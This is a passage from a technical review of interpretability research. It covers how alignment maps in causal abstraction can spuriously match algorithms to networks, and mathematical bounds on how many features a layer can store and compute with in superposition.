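The first number in the code represents the stored bit, with 1 and 2 meaning 0, and 3 and 4 meaning 1. The second number is the spare. Copying the stored bit from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) gives the code (3, 1), for which the algorithm answers "no". No input produces this code, so we can choose which activation it stands for. We pick an unused one with negative u, such as (−1, 7), and the network outputs "no" as required. Of the twelve mixed codes like this one, six need an unused activation with positive u and six need one with negative u, and there are plenty of both.

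Every swap now gives the algorithm's answer, although the rest of the network still only checks the sign of u. We compared the stored bit with x₂ when we decided where to send each code.

Sutter and colleagues do the same thing layer by layer for networks in general. Even with all the swaps included, only countably many activations occur in a network, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many real values. A map can therefore encode the activations so that each coordinate identifies the whole input, which is enough to look up the value of any variable. Because the network is continuous, if one activation produces a given answer without a tie, so do all activations close enough to it. Uncountably many activations therefore produce each answer, and the map needs only countably many of them.

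### Do the assumptions hold?

The set of possible texts is countable, and so is the set of digital images. The proof also relies on real numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so one coordinate cannot distinguish all the texts a language model might receive. Using several neurons for each variable would provide more values, but the argument from uncountability still doesn't literally apply to a physical machine.

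Injectivity is easier to dispute, since ReLU discards information. It fails in the hand-built network for the puzzle with two pairs of objects. The first hidden layer records only the gap within each pair, so the inputs (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) both give (0, 0, 0, 1) there. No map can match this network to an algorithm that stores the first object in that layer. Some algorithms are therefore ruled out when a network discards information.

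Many networks apparently keep the information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard type of language model, is injective at every layer with probability 1 when its weights are random. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability zero. The proof does not extend to trained weights, so they sampled 1.28 million inputs to a small trained MLP, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations. However, the smallest distance between any two points fell from 0.085 for the inputs to about 0.0003 for the activations in the third layer, so a map may need great precision to extract the information.

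The other assumptions are weaker restrictions. Output-surjectivity is trivial for most yes/no tasks. It can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is much larger than the width of its last layer, because some tokens might then never get the highest score, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Matchable orderings exclude algorithms with more sequential steps than the network has layers, which matters for a three-layer MLP and much less for a large model. The proof also needs the network to solve the task, but a network can reach a high IIA without solving it.

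### High scores on networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also trained three kinds of alignment map, because a theorem about lookup tables might have no practical importance. The first is the identity map, with which the search only chooses neurons. The second is an orthogonal map, which rotates or reflects the activations, as in the original alignment search. The third is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a neural network that can be run backwards exactly and is therefore always a bijection. Its complexity grows with its width and number of layers.

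They began with the puzzle and an MLP that solved it with over 99% accuracy. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 others. Under orthogonal maps, the score for the algorithm with three comparisons was much lower in the third layer, as in the original experiment. Under a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in every layer, so where the network appeared to keep the comparisons depended on the choice of map.

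In an MLP with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80%, although the network had learned nothing. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

For one algorithm, which stores the first object and does all the comparing afterwards, IIA stayed near 50% under every kind of map. The RevNet exceeded 99% on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but could not get above 55% when trained on the full set. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes. This conclusion is consistent with the very short distances between activations.

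Their second task involves language models. For a prompt like "Ana and Tom met at the bar. Tom gave a mango to", the right continuation is "Ana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a suite of open language models with copies saved at many stages of training.

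With RevNets, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. After full training, the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters still could not do the task. The algorithm could be aligned with them too, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. The results for the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, show how much depends on the map:

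| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including at random initialisation |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Orthogonal | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy |

A model that can't identify the recipient is not running an algorithm that does. The scores are possible because IIA is measured on runs with a swap, where the map determines which activation the rest of the model receives. An IIA of 100% under a powerful map is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

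Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they can find almost any algorithm. There is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, so they can't settle on a compromise. Researchers had the same trouble with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from an activation. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property rather than read it from the activation. Researchers proposed tests for memorisation and measures of a probe's complexity, but never agreed on a solution.

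The last row of the table seems to support linear maps, since their scores rose as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot make it formal. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may supply part of the answer.

### How far the replies go

One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Building it takes complete knowledge of the network and of the algorithm's answer to every swap, and Sutter and colleagues themselves describe it as extreme overfitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn the required maps, but this is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. In the other cases, RevNets learned maps that worked on swaps outside their training data. The difficulty of learning the maps is therefore little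 reason to trust an IIA score measured in the usual way.

The learned map for the mango task failed a harder test, with low IIA on test prompts that shared no names with the training prompts. Experimenters can therefore hold out whole kinds of input, such as a set of names, and not just a random sample of prompts. This should distinguish a map that matches a real mechanism, and so still works on the new inputs, from one that has memorised facts about particular names.

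Even this test is not conclusive, because a large enough map trained on enough names might learn to compare names in general, and could then pass the test on a model with random weights. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the earlier control with untrained networks and discounting the original score if the control also scores highly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementation. In their view, a causal explanation should let us control a system and answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The maps in the theorem do this perfectly for every question the algorithm covers, and the proof can be used to build them. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. Good explanations also let us predict what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training.

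They illustrate this with a child who has learned the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she makes the three comparisons and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed when the second pair is two arrows. If she fails, her method was narrower than we thought. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

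This explains well what is wrong with the map for u and v. We built that map from the algorithm's own answers, so it can't predict anything we didn't already know. The explanation only partly resolves the dilemma. Researchers can use prediction to recognize a bad map afterwards, but not to determine which maps to allow at the start, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits to differ between systems and tasks. Keeping the permissive definition also has a serious drawback, because "this network implements that algorithm" becomes true of nearly every network that is large enough, keeps its inputs distinct and solves the task. The control is also weaker than it sounds, since in a model with random weights it amounts to finding an activation that produces the desired name.

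### More than one correct explanation

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that several algorithms can match the same network and one algorithm can match different subspaces of it.

Addition is an example that needs no rotation. A network copies three positive numbers a, b and c into three hidden neurons, and its output neuron adds them in one step. One algorithm computes a + b and then adds c, while another computes b + c and then adds a. Suppose the original run is on (1, 2, 3) and the source run is on (5, 6, 9). Copying the first two hidden neurons from the source run into the original run gives 5 + 6 + 3 = 14, which is the first algorithm's output when its stored sum is changed to 11. Copying the last two instead gives 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, which is the second algorithm's output when its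 stored sum is changed to 15. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100%, although the network computes neither intermediate sum.

Here a researcher can prefer the most detailed account that passes, in which the network holds three numbers and adds them all at once. Both algorithms are simplifications of that account, so they don't really conflict. This rule can't decide between the three-gate circuit for the puzzle and its rewired version, because they have the same number of variables. That choice still depends on whether the permitted maps include the bijection that connects them.

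A successful swap under a linear map is better evidence than one under a ten-layer RevNet, but researchers still disagree about what it establishes. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that changing a subspace can alter a network's output by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the researcher had in mind. Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the result, and that they depend on the definition of causality.

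### Narrowing the choice

Some work from 2026 looks for conditions under which an abstraction is unique, or at least stable. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with a given abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and ask which re-descriptions of the coordinates preserve every such abstraction. A re-description does so if it applies an invertible function inside each block and then reorders the coordinates, provided one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other re-description breaks at least one abstraction built on the blocks, though it may preserve others.

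They show what goes wrong with an example of two bits, each its own block. The first bit is replaced with the XOR of the two, which is 1 when they differ. Fixing the original first bit at 0 now requires copying the second coordinate into the first, instead of setting a variable to a constant. The first concept also depends on both coordinates. The bijection between the two puzzle circuits mixes variables in almost the same way, so the theorem gives a precise reason to be suspicious of it.

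The result also suggests that linearity may be the wrong requirement. The safe class excludes a rotation that mixes two blocks but includes a highly non-linear function within one block. In a small test on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data well enough. They translated edits to a concept from the reference model into each of the four, and the edited outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The theorem narrows the ways of restating an established explanation, but it can't identify the first explanation because it takes the blocks and the abstraction as given.

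In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) aim to learn the high-level model from data rather than test a proposed algorithm. They assume that the low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that these factors form a valid abstraction. Their uniqueness result also requires each factor to have two anchors, one low-level variable that feeds into it and no other factor, and another that receives input from it and no other factor. An anchor's connections match those of its factor, so one can read the factors off a table of which variables affect which. The factors' connections are then unique up to the order in which the factors are listed.

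The values of a factor are less certain, since any invertible function of them would work equally well. If each factor is a linear function of the variables that feed it, only its scale and zero point are undetermined. On artificial data, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least one side of the model was linear and 0.63 when everything was non-linear. Saulus and colleagues report considerable variation between examples.

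This greatly narrows the acceptable explanations for systems with the right wiring, but it is unclear how many neural networks have it. In an ordinary MLP, every neuron in one layer can affect every neuron in the next, so, strictly speaking, the only factor between the two layers is the entire layer. That abstraction is correct but useless. A more informative answer requires a sparser graph that only approximates the network, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee that there is just one good approximation.

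*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* reformulates the subject in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them and how those maps combine. The central condition is that the order of intervening and translating makes no difference. If this holds for all the interventions at once, and in a way that respects how they combine, the abstraction is what category theorists call a natural transformation. This brings constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and alignment maps under one definition, which makes them easier to compare but does not by itself rule out any explanations. A stricter version in the same work requires individual mechanisms to match, not only the effects of interventions. It rules out some explanations, but a researcher still has to decide beforehand which re-descriptions of the activations to allow.

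## How many features can one layer store and still read back?

Researchers mostly allow linear re-descriptions because they expect features to be directions in activation space. Superposition lets a layer hold more of these directions than it has neurons. The number of features that fit depends on how many are active at once and on the kind of decoder that reads them back.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

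The overlap of two directions is the inner product of the unit vectors along them. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions coincide. Choosing directions at random can produce many with small overlaps. Suppose each vector has d coordinates, and a coin toss sets each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d, so that every vector has length 1. The overlap of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, which mostly cancel. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical size of the overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016.

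Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument to count how many vectors can have small overlaps all at once:

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent random numbers strays from its expected value. It implies that two given vectors overlap by ε or more, in either direction, with probability at most 2exp(−ε²d/2).
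2. Among m vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps this much is less than m²exp(−ε²d/2).
3. If m is at most exp(ε²d/4), this probability is less than 1. Some choice of m vectors must therefore have every overlap below ε.

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24, which gives roughly 28,000 directions. For ε = 0.2 it is 40.96, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. The formula gives only a lower bound. At ε = 0.05 that bound is 12 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones exist. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how small the overlaps can be. Once directions greatly outnumber dimensions, some pair must overlap by nearly 1/√d or more.

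The same count follows from a lemma that Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. For a fixed error tolerance, any m points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to log m, with the distances between them nearly unchanged. If the points are the origin and the tips of perpendicular unit vectors, the vectors stay nearly perpendicular, because lengths and distances determine angles.

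### Interference between active features

Small overlaps can add up. Suppose an activation is a sum of k feature directions, each multiplied by a strength between −1 and 1. Projecting the activation onto one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus an error of up to k times the largest overlap. With the 28,000 directions above, ten other active features could shift a reading by almost 1, which is the most the feature can contribute.

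With k active features, the error stays below ε if every overlap is smaller than ε/k. The counting formula then gives a width of d = 4k² ln m/ε². For a million features and errors below 1/2, that is about 220 dimensions with one active feature, 22,000 with ten and 2.2 million with a hundred. By this formula, a layer of 4,096 neurons is wide enough for only four active features.

This calculation assumes that none of the overlaps cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the directions and the set of k active features are both random. Interference then behaves like noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d), because most of the overlaps cancel. With ten active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.05.

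The largest of m such errors is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. A threshold of 1/2 therefore separates all the active features from the inactive ones, with high probability, once d exceeds roughly 8k ln m. By this estimate, 4,096 dimensions can hold a million features with about 37 active, compared with the four that the worst-case construction guarantees. The gap widens as k grows. For 34 million features with 300 active, roughly the figures for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, the worst-case formula gives about 25 million dimensions and the random one about 42,000. Text lies between the two cases, since its features are not independent and those that often occur together may also interfere with each other.

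### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

Whether a feature counts as readable depends on the definition. Hänni and colleagues distinguish three for features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

- A feature is **linearly separable** if, along some direction, every input that has the feature scores higher than every input that lacks it.
- Features are **ε-linearly represented** if each has a linear readout that is within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input.
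- Features are **ReLU-linearly represented** if applying ReLU to linear readouts gives a small error on average over the inputs. Individual inputs may have large errors.

The two-feature code h = f₁ − f₂ shows the difference. As long as at most one feature is present, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ exactly, and f₁ is also separable because h is highest when f₁ is present. The most accurate linear readout, h/2 + 1/4, gives 3/4, 1/4 and −1/4 for h = 1, 0 and −1, but the correct values are 1, 0 and 0. Each output is off by 1/4, so the code is ε-linear only for ε above 1/4. Shi and colleagues calculate that if the two features are independent and equally common, a linear readout can account for only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are. A layer may therefore store a feature even when a linear probe fails to find it.

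Separability also doesn't guarantee that a network can compute with the features. Hänni and colleagues consider activations that fill a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. One feature is present when x₁ is positive and the other when x₂ is positive, so both are separable. Their AND should be 1 at (0.001, 0.5) and 0 at (−0.001, 0.5). The output of an MLP layer can change by at most some fixed multiple of the change in its input. Whatever that multiple is, some points on opposite sides of the boundary are too close together for the layer to give about 1 for one and about 0 for the other. So no MLP layer can make the AND ε-linear for any ε below 1/2.

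Hänni and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that no MLP layer can make the AND even separable, but their example doesn't support it. Three neurons are enough to compute

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and is positive exactly when both features are present. The stronger conclusion does hold if one feature includes its boundary and the other doesn't, as with x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, but only because of points that lie exactly on a boundary. In practice, the problem is that the answer can be tiny. At (0.001, 0.5) it is 0.001, and interference of 0.01 could reverse it.

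ε-linear features combine without this problem. If y₁ and y₂ are readings with errors below ε, the neuron ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1) computes the AND with an error below 2ε. The error has doubled, however, so a network that computes many new features in sequence needs some way to correct it.

### How wide a layer must be for linear readout

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means a linear readout recovers each strength. They ask how wide a layer must be for both to hold, with an error below ε on every input with at most k active features.

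The random construction shows that O(k² log m) neurons are enough for a fixed ε. Their main new result is a lower bound of

Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)),

for a fixed ε below 1/2 and m above 5k³/ε². The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features that can be active at once therefore takes nearly four times as many neurons, while doubling a stock of a million features takes only about 5% more. Exponentially many features can fit in a layer as long as few are active together.

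The lower bound is harder to prove than it looks, because feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), only 45 degrees away. The readout (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the readout (0, 1) does the reverse, so there is no interference at all. A feature's readout only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The proof has to cover every such arrangement:

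1. Make an m × m table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to each feature's direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table has rank at most d, because all the vectors have d coordinates.
2. A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 implies that a low-rank table with a diagonal close to 1 has a large entry somewhere else. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains two that interfere by more than ε/k.
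3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere this much. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every group of that size contains a line must have many lines. There are enough that some readout responds to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k.
4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. An input on which exactly those k features are fully active shifts the reading by more than ε.

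The distinction between directions and readouts matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn both. Researchers have been unsure which of the two is a feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which linear recovery works even though all the features have nearly the same direction and each feature's readout is nearly perpendicular to its direction. The width grows at the same rate as before, though with a much larger constant. But if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's readout must nearly coincide with its direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

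A ReLU made the two-feature code exact, but Garg and colleagues prove that it can't reduce the width needed by much. When features are either present or absent and k is below √m, the same lower bound holds even if each reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and applying ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate inputs that the linear readout doesn't already separate.

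### Non-linear decoding and compressed sensing

A more powerful decoder needs far fewer neurons. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of linear measurements. Candès, Donoho, Romberg and Tao established its central results in 2006. If an activation satisfies linear representation, its d neuron values are linear measurements of the list of m feature strengths.

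Basis pursuit, a standard decoder, picks the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute value among those that would produce the observed activation. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every list with at most k active features, and the required width is only O(k log(m/k)). Random directions are suitable with high probability. For a million features, k ln(m/k) is about 115 when ten are active and 920 when a hundred are, while k² ln m is about 1,400 and 138,000. These figures omit constants, so they show how fast the two requirements grow rather than actual widths.

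Small pairwise overlaps do not guarantee that features can be read back. Two lists of k active features can differ in up to 2k places, and no decoder can tell them apart if those differences cancel out in the activation. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. These are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same activation as an input with none. The usual condition, the restricted isometry property, excludes such cases by requiring every combination of up to 2k directions to keep roughly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular.

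A researcher can run basis pursuit, but a neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum and one ReLU. An activation may therefore contain features that a researcher can recover but the next layer can't read in a single step. Garg and colleagues also point out that a layer with d neurons takes only d readings of the previous layer, even if exponentially many features are available, so it must do more than extract features one by one.

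### Are the stored features unique?

All these bounds take the feature directions as given. In practice a researcher has only the activations, and sparse autoencoders of different sizes, or with different random starting points, find different features in them. The same three mathematicians and computer scientists address this in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They define a dictionary as a list of M directions together with a rule that describes each activation as a sum of at most K of them, with positive strengths. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

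- **An exact dictionary exists.** It reproduces every activation with no error.
- **Descriptions are unambiguous.** Every combination of up to 2K directions keeps at least a fixed fraction of the length it would have if they were perpendicular, so no activation has two descriptions with K or fewer features. Competing dictionaries must meet the corresponding condition for their own K.
- **The inputs are rich.** Every set of K features occurs together, and their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

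Under these assumptions, any exact dictionary of the same size that also uses at most K features per input can differ from the original only in the order of its entries. Every exact dictionary must use at least K features on some input, and an exact dictionary with even one fewer entry must use at least 2K on some input. Peng and colleagues therefore call the original features atomic.

The smallest case has K = 1. Suppose three features never occur together, and their directions point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). We can drop the third from the dictionary and describe it as a sum of the other two, but the longest description then grows from one feature to two.

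The general proof connects each original feature to the entries that a competing dictionary uses to rebuild it. If the competitor always uses fewer than 2K entries, Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that every original feature can be paired with a different entry, so the competitor can't be smaller than the original. A smaller dictionary must therefore use at least 2K entries on some input, and for almost every choice of directions this minimum is much higher. In 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer entries than the original must use at least 411 on some input, as long as it has more than 4,096 entries. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They provide proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

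The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries, which can contain redundant entries. The richness assumption is also demanding, because some features never occur without others. For example, a text about jazz is always about music, so one can subtract part of the "music" direction from the "jazz" direction and compensate by raising the strength of "music" on jazz texts. Each feature is still active on the same texts, but the directions are no longer unique. Features that lie along curves are another difficulty for a theory in which each feature is a single direction.

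Real autoencoders are also too small and only approximate. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, the recovery principle. If the data are varied enough, and a dictionary has the right limit on active features and is close to the best possible for its size, then it contains approximately the most common atomic features. Larger dictionaries should then keep these and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak because, if the frequency of the n-th most common feature falls as 1/n², the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size.

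They tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 entries on embeddings of 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their overlap was at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 entries, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

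The theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear as a dictionary grows and later return. In the Gemini autoencoders, an entry for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in the one with 2,048 entries and 95% in the largest. The drop vanished when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest, so the limit on active entries, rather than the number of entries, may have caused it.

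These results are good evidence that autoencoders find more stable structure than their reputation suggests, but weaker evidence that there is a unique set of atoms. An overlap of 0.7 allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart, and about 30% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 entries did not persist even by that standard. The tests covered only finished embeddings, and Peng and colleagues leave the internal layers of language models for later work.

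## How much can a network compute with features in superposition?

A layer that can't read all the stored features one by one may still be able to compute with them. Hänni and colleagues study this with a task they call universal AND. Each input has m features, each 0 or 1, with at most k active. The layer has to represent the AND of every pair ε-linearly, meaning that each pair has a linear readout that is always within ε of the correct value. A layer with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

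### Sharing neurons between pairs

Their construction uses far fewer:

1. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, all with weight 1. Any given feature is in the subset with probability p.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1. It therefore outputs zero unless at least two of its features are active, and outputs c − 1 if c of them are.
3. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

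If both features are active, each of those neurons outputs at least 1, so their average is at least 1. Otherwise, the average is above zero only if other active features happen to reach the same neurons.

Take 1,000 features, 20,000 neurons and p = 1/10. Each neuron receives about 100 features, and any two features have about 200 neurons in common. With three features active, a typical reading for one pair looks like this:

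| Active features | Correct AND | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.1 |
| One member of the pair and two others | 0 | 0.2 |
| Three others | 0 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the third feature connects to about a tenth of the 200 shared neurons and raises each of their outputs by 1, which adds 0.1 to the average. In the second row, each of the two outsiders adds 0.1 in the same way. In the third row, a shared neuron has a nonzero output only if it receives input from at least two of the three outsiders, which is rare.

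Random connections will serve some pairs worse than others. But adding up the failure probabilities over all pairs and inputs shows that, with probability above 99.9%, all 499,500 readings fall on the correct side of 1/2 on every input with at most three active features. The layer has one neuron for every 25 pairs, and each neuron contributes to the readings of nearly 5,000 pairs.

### How the errors grow

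Each additional active feature reaches a fraction p of the neurons that a pair shares, so k of them add about kp to the reading. If neither member of the pair is active, the error is only about k²p²/2. A smaller p means less interference, but two features share only p²d neurons on average, and if that number is too small, the reading becomes unreliable for some pairs.

Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons however wide the layer is. They bound the error by a constant times k²log²m/√d when at least one member of the pair is active, and by a constant times k³log⁴m/d when neither is. For a fixed k, both bounds shrink as the layer widens, the first more slowly. Keeping the error below ε then requires a width of 1/ε² times a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows as m², so the layer computes exponentially more new features than it has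 neurons.

The theorem's width is proportional to log⁸m/ε², and for a million features log⁸m is about 25 billion. Much of this factor comes from a loose bound in the proof, which replaces both error terms with the larger log⁴m/√d. Using only the error term that shrinks more slowly would reduce the factor to log⁴m, or about 160,000. The example with 20,000 neurons achieves a still smaller width because p is chosen to suit that case.

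The same layer can provide other logic gates with little extra computation. The OR of two features is their sum minus their AND, and the XOR is their sum minus twice their AND. Changing the bias from −1 to −(n − 1) gives ANDs of n features, provided that each neuron receives a larger share of the features. The outputs of every small logic circuit are weighted sums of such ANDs, so one layer of the network can represent them, but the number of inputs per AND can double with each layer of the circuit.

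### Inputs that are themselves in superposition

So far the network has received each feature as a separate input number. In a real network the input features would be in superposition too, encoded together in a vector of d numbers. The obvious remedy is to estimate each feature by projecting the vector onto that feature's direction, then feed the estimates to the same neurons as before. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do both.

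Hänni and colleagues give two widths for this case, Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons in their abstract and Õ(√m) in their theorem on superposed inputs. For a million features, ignoring logarithmic factors, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons. In the appendix, the √m width applies to a single layer whose outputs only have to be read off. The exponent 2/3 comes from a condition that applies when a layer must clean up its features so that later layers can compute with them.

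The construction with estimated features needs about m^(2/3) neurons rather than √m, even for outputs that are only read off. The estimate of an inactive feature is off from zero by about 1/√d, and each neuron adds up roughly m/√d such estimates. If their signs are random, the total error is about √(m/d^1.5). With a million features and 1,000 neurons, the error is about 5.6, much larger than the signal of 1. It falls to about 1 only at 10,000 neurons, which is m^(2/3).

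Another theorem in the same work shows that the smaller figure is achievable after all, but that it isn't a minimum either. Its construction draws weights at random from a normal distribution, has no biases, and doesn't estimate individual features. To read the AND of two features, one adds the outputs of the neurons for which the two features' weights have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the rest, and rescales.

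A simplified version with weights of 1 and −1 shows why this works. Suppose only the two features in question are active. If their weights in a neuron have the same sign, the neuron's total is 2 or −2, and its output after ReLU is 2 or 0, which averages 1. If the weights have opposite signs, the total and the output are both 0. The same-sign neurons therefore output 1 more on average. If only the first feature is active, the outputs don't depend on the second feature's weights, so the two groups have the same average. Other active features add noise, which averages out at a rate of about 1/√d, and they also weaken the signal by a factor of about √k.

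For any fixed number of active features, this works whenever m is at most some fixed power of d, such as d² or d¹⁰. The noise from inactive features disappears because the stored vector contains only the active features' contributions, and the random weights turn each feature's direction into its own random pattern across the neurons. The theorem assumes that all input vectors have about the same length. If the number of active features varies, the network needs two more layers to equalise the lengths.

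A network's layers can have this property without any training. A linear probe may therefore find the AND of two concepts in a layer even though the network never uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains Marks's 2024 finding that the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts can be read from language models. They add that some of the features found by sparse autoencoders may likewise be by-products that play no part in the model's computation.

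### Correcting errors between layers

Since each AND can double the error in its inputs, the error after ten layers of ANDs could be a thousand times the original.

Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. The correction layer gives every feature a new code, made of about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons with random signs. Each neuron adds up the estimates of the features assigned to it, with those signs, and rounds the total to the nearest whole number. Rounding is possible with ReLUs, because the function

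3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

is exactly 0 for x below 1/3 and exactly 1 for x above 2/3. A staircase of such steps rounds larger numbers. If the total is off by less than 1/3, rounding removes the error completely, and what remains is the ordinary interference between the new codes.

This works only if the error in each neuron's total stays below 1/3, which limits the number of features. Suppose there are d = 10,000 neurons and m = 1,000,000 features, few of them active. Each neuron then adds up about 10,000 estimates, each off by about 0.01. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is too much. The limit on m is therefore somewhat below d^1.5, by constant and logarithmic factors.

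The resulting theorem covers logic circuits with m gates per layer and a number of layers at most polynomial in m. A network of width Õ(m^(2/3)k²) and twice the circuit's depth can emulate such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most k features are active at every stage. Shi and colleagues point out that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so this result is less secure than the ones for a single layer.

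If a width of m^(2/3) is enough for m gates, the number of gates can grow as d^1.5 in a network of width d. Hänni and colleagues guess informally that the true capacity is about d² features, because a d × d weight matrix has only d² entries to specify the computation.

### A lower bound from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider networks with a fixed design whose parameters determine which function the network computes. The network must compute an ordered list of m′ ANDs, each of two out of m features, and the same design must work for every possible list. Different lists require different parameter settings, so there must be at least as many settings as lists.

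The bound is easy to work out for 1,000 features and 1,000 ANDs:

1. There are 499,500 possible pairs for the first AND, 499,499 for the second, and so on. The product of these 1,000 numbers is about 2 to the power 18,900.
2. The parameters must therefore hold about 18,900 bits.
3. If each parameter has 8 bits, the network needs about 2,400 parameters.
4. If the parameters form one square table, with as many outputs as inputs, the layer needs at least 49 neurons, since 49² = 2,401.

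A network without superposition would use 1,000 neurons, so the bound allows a twentyfold reduction, but it doesn't show that a network with 49 neurons exists. In general, the parameters need Ω(m′ log m′) bits. If a network has a constant number of square layers and a constant number of bits per parameter, its width must be Ω(√(m′ log m′)), so d neurons can compute at most O(d²/log d) features of this kind.

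The argument makes no assumptions about activation functions or wiring. If shorter parameters were enough for most lists, two people who both had the network could use it to compress most messages. The sender would match each message to a list and send only the parameters for that list. The receiver would run the network on every input, identify the list it computes, and recover the message. No scheme can shorten most messages, so shorter parameters can't be enough for most lists.

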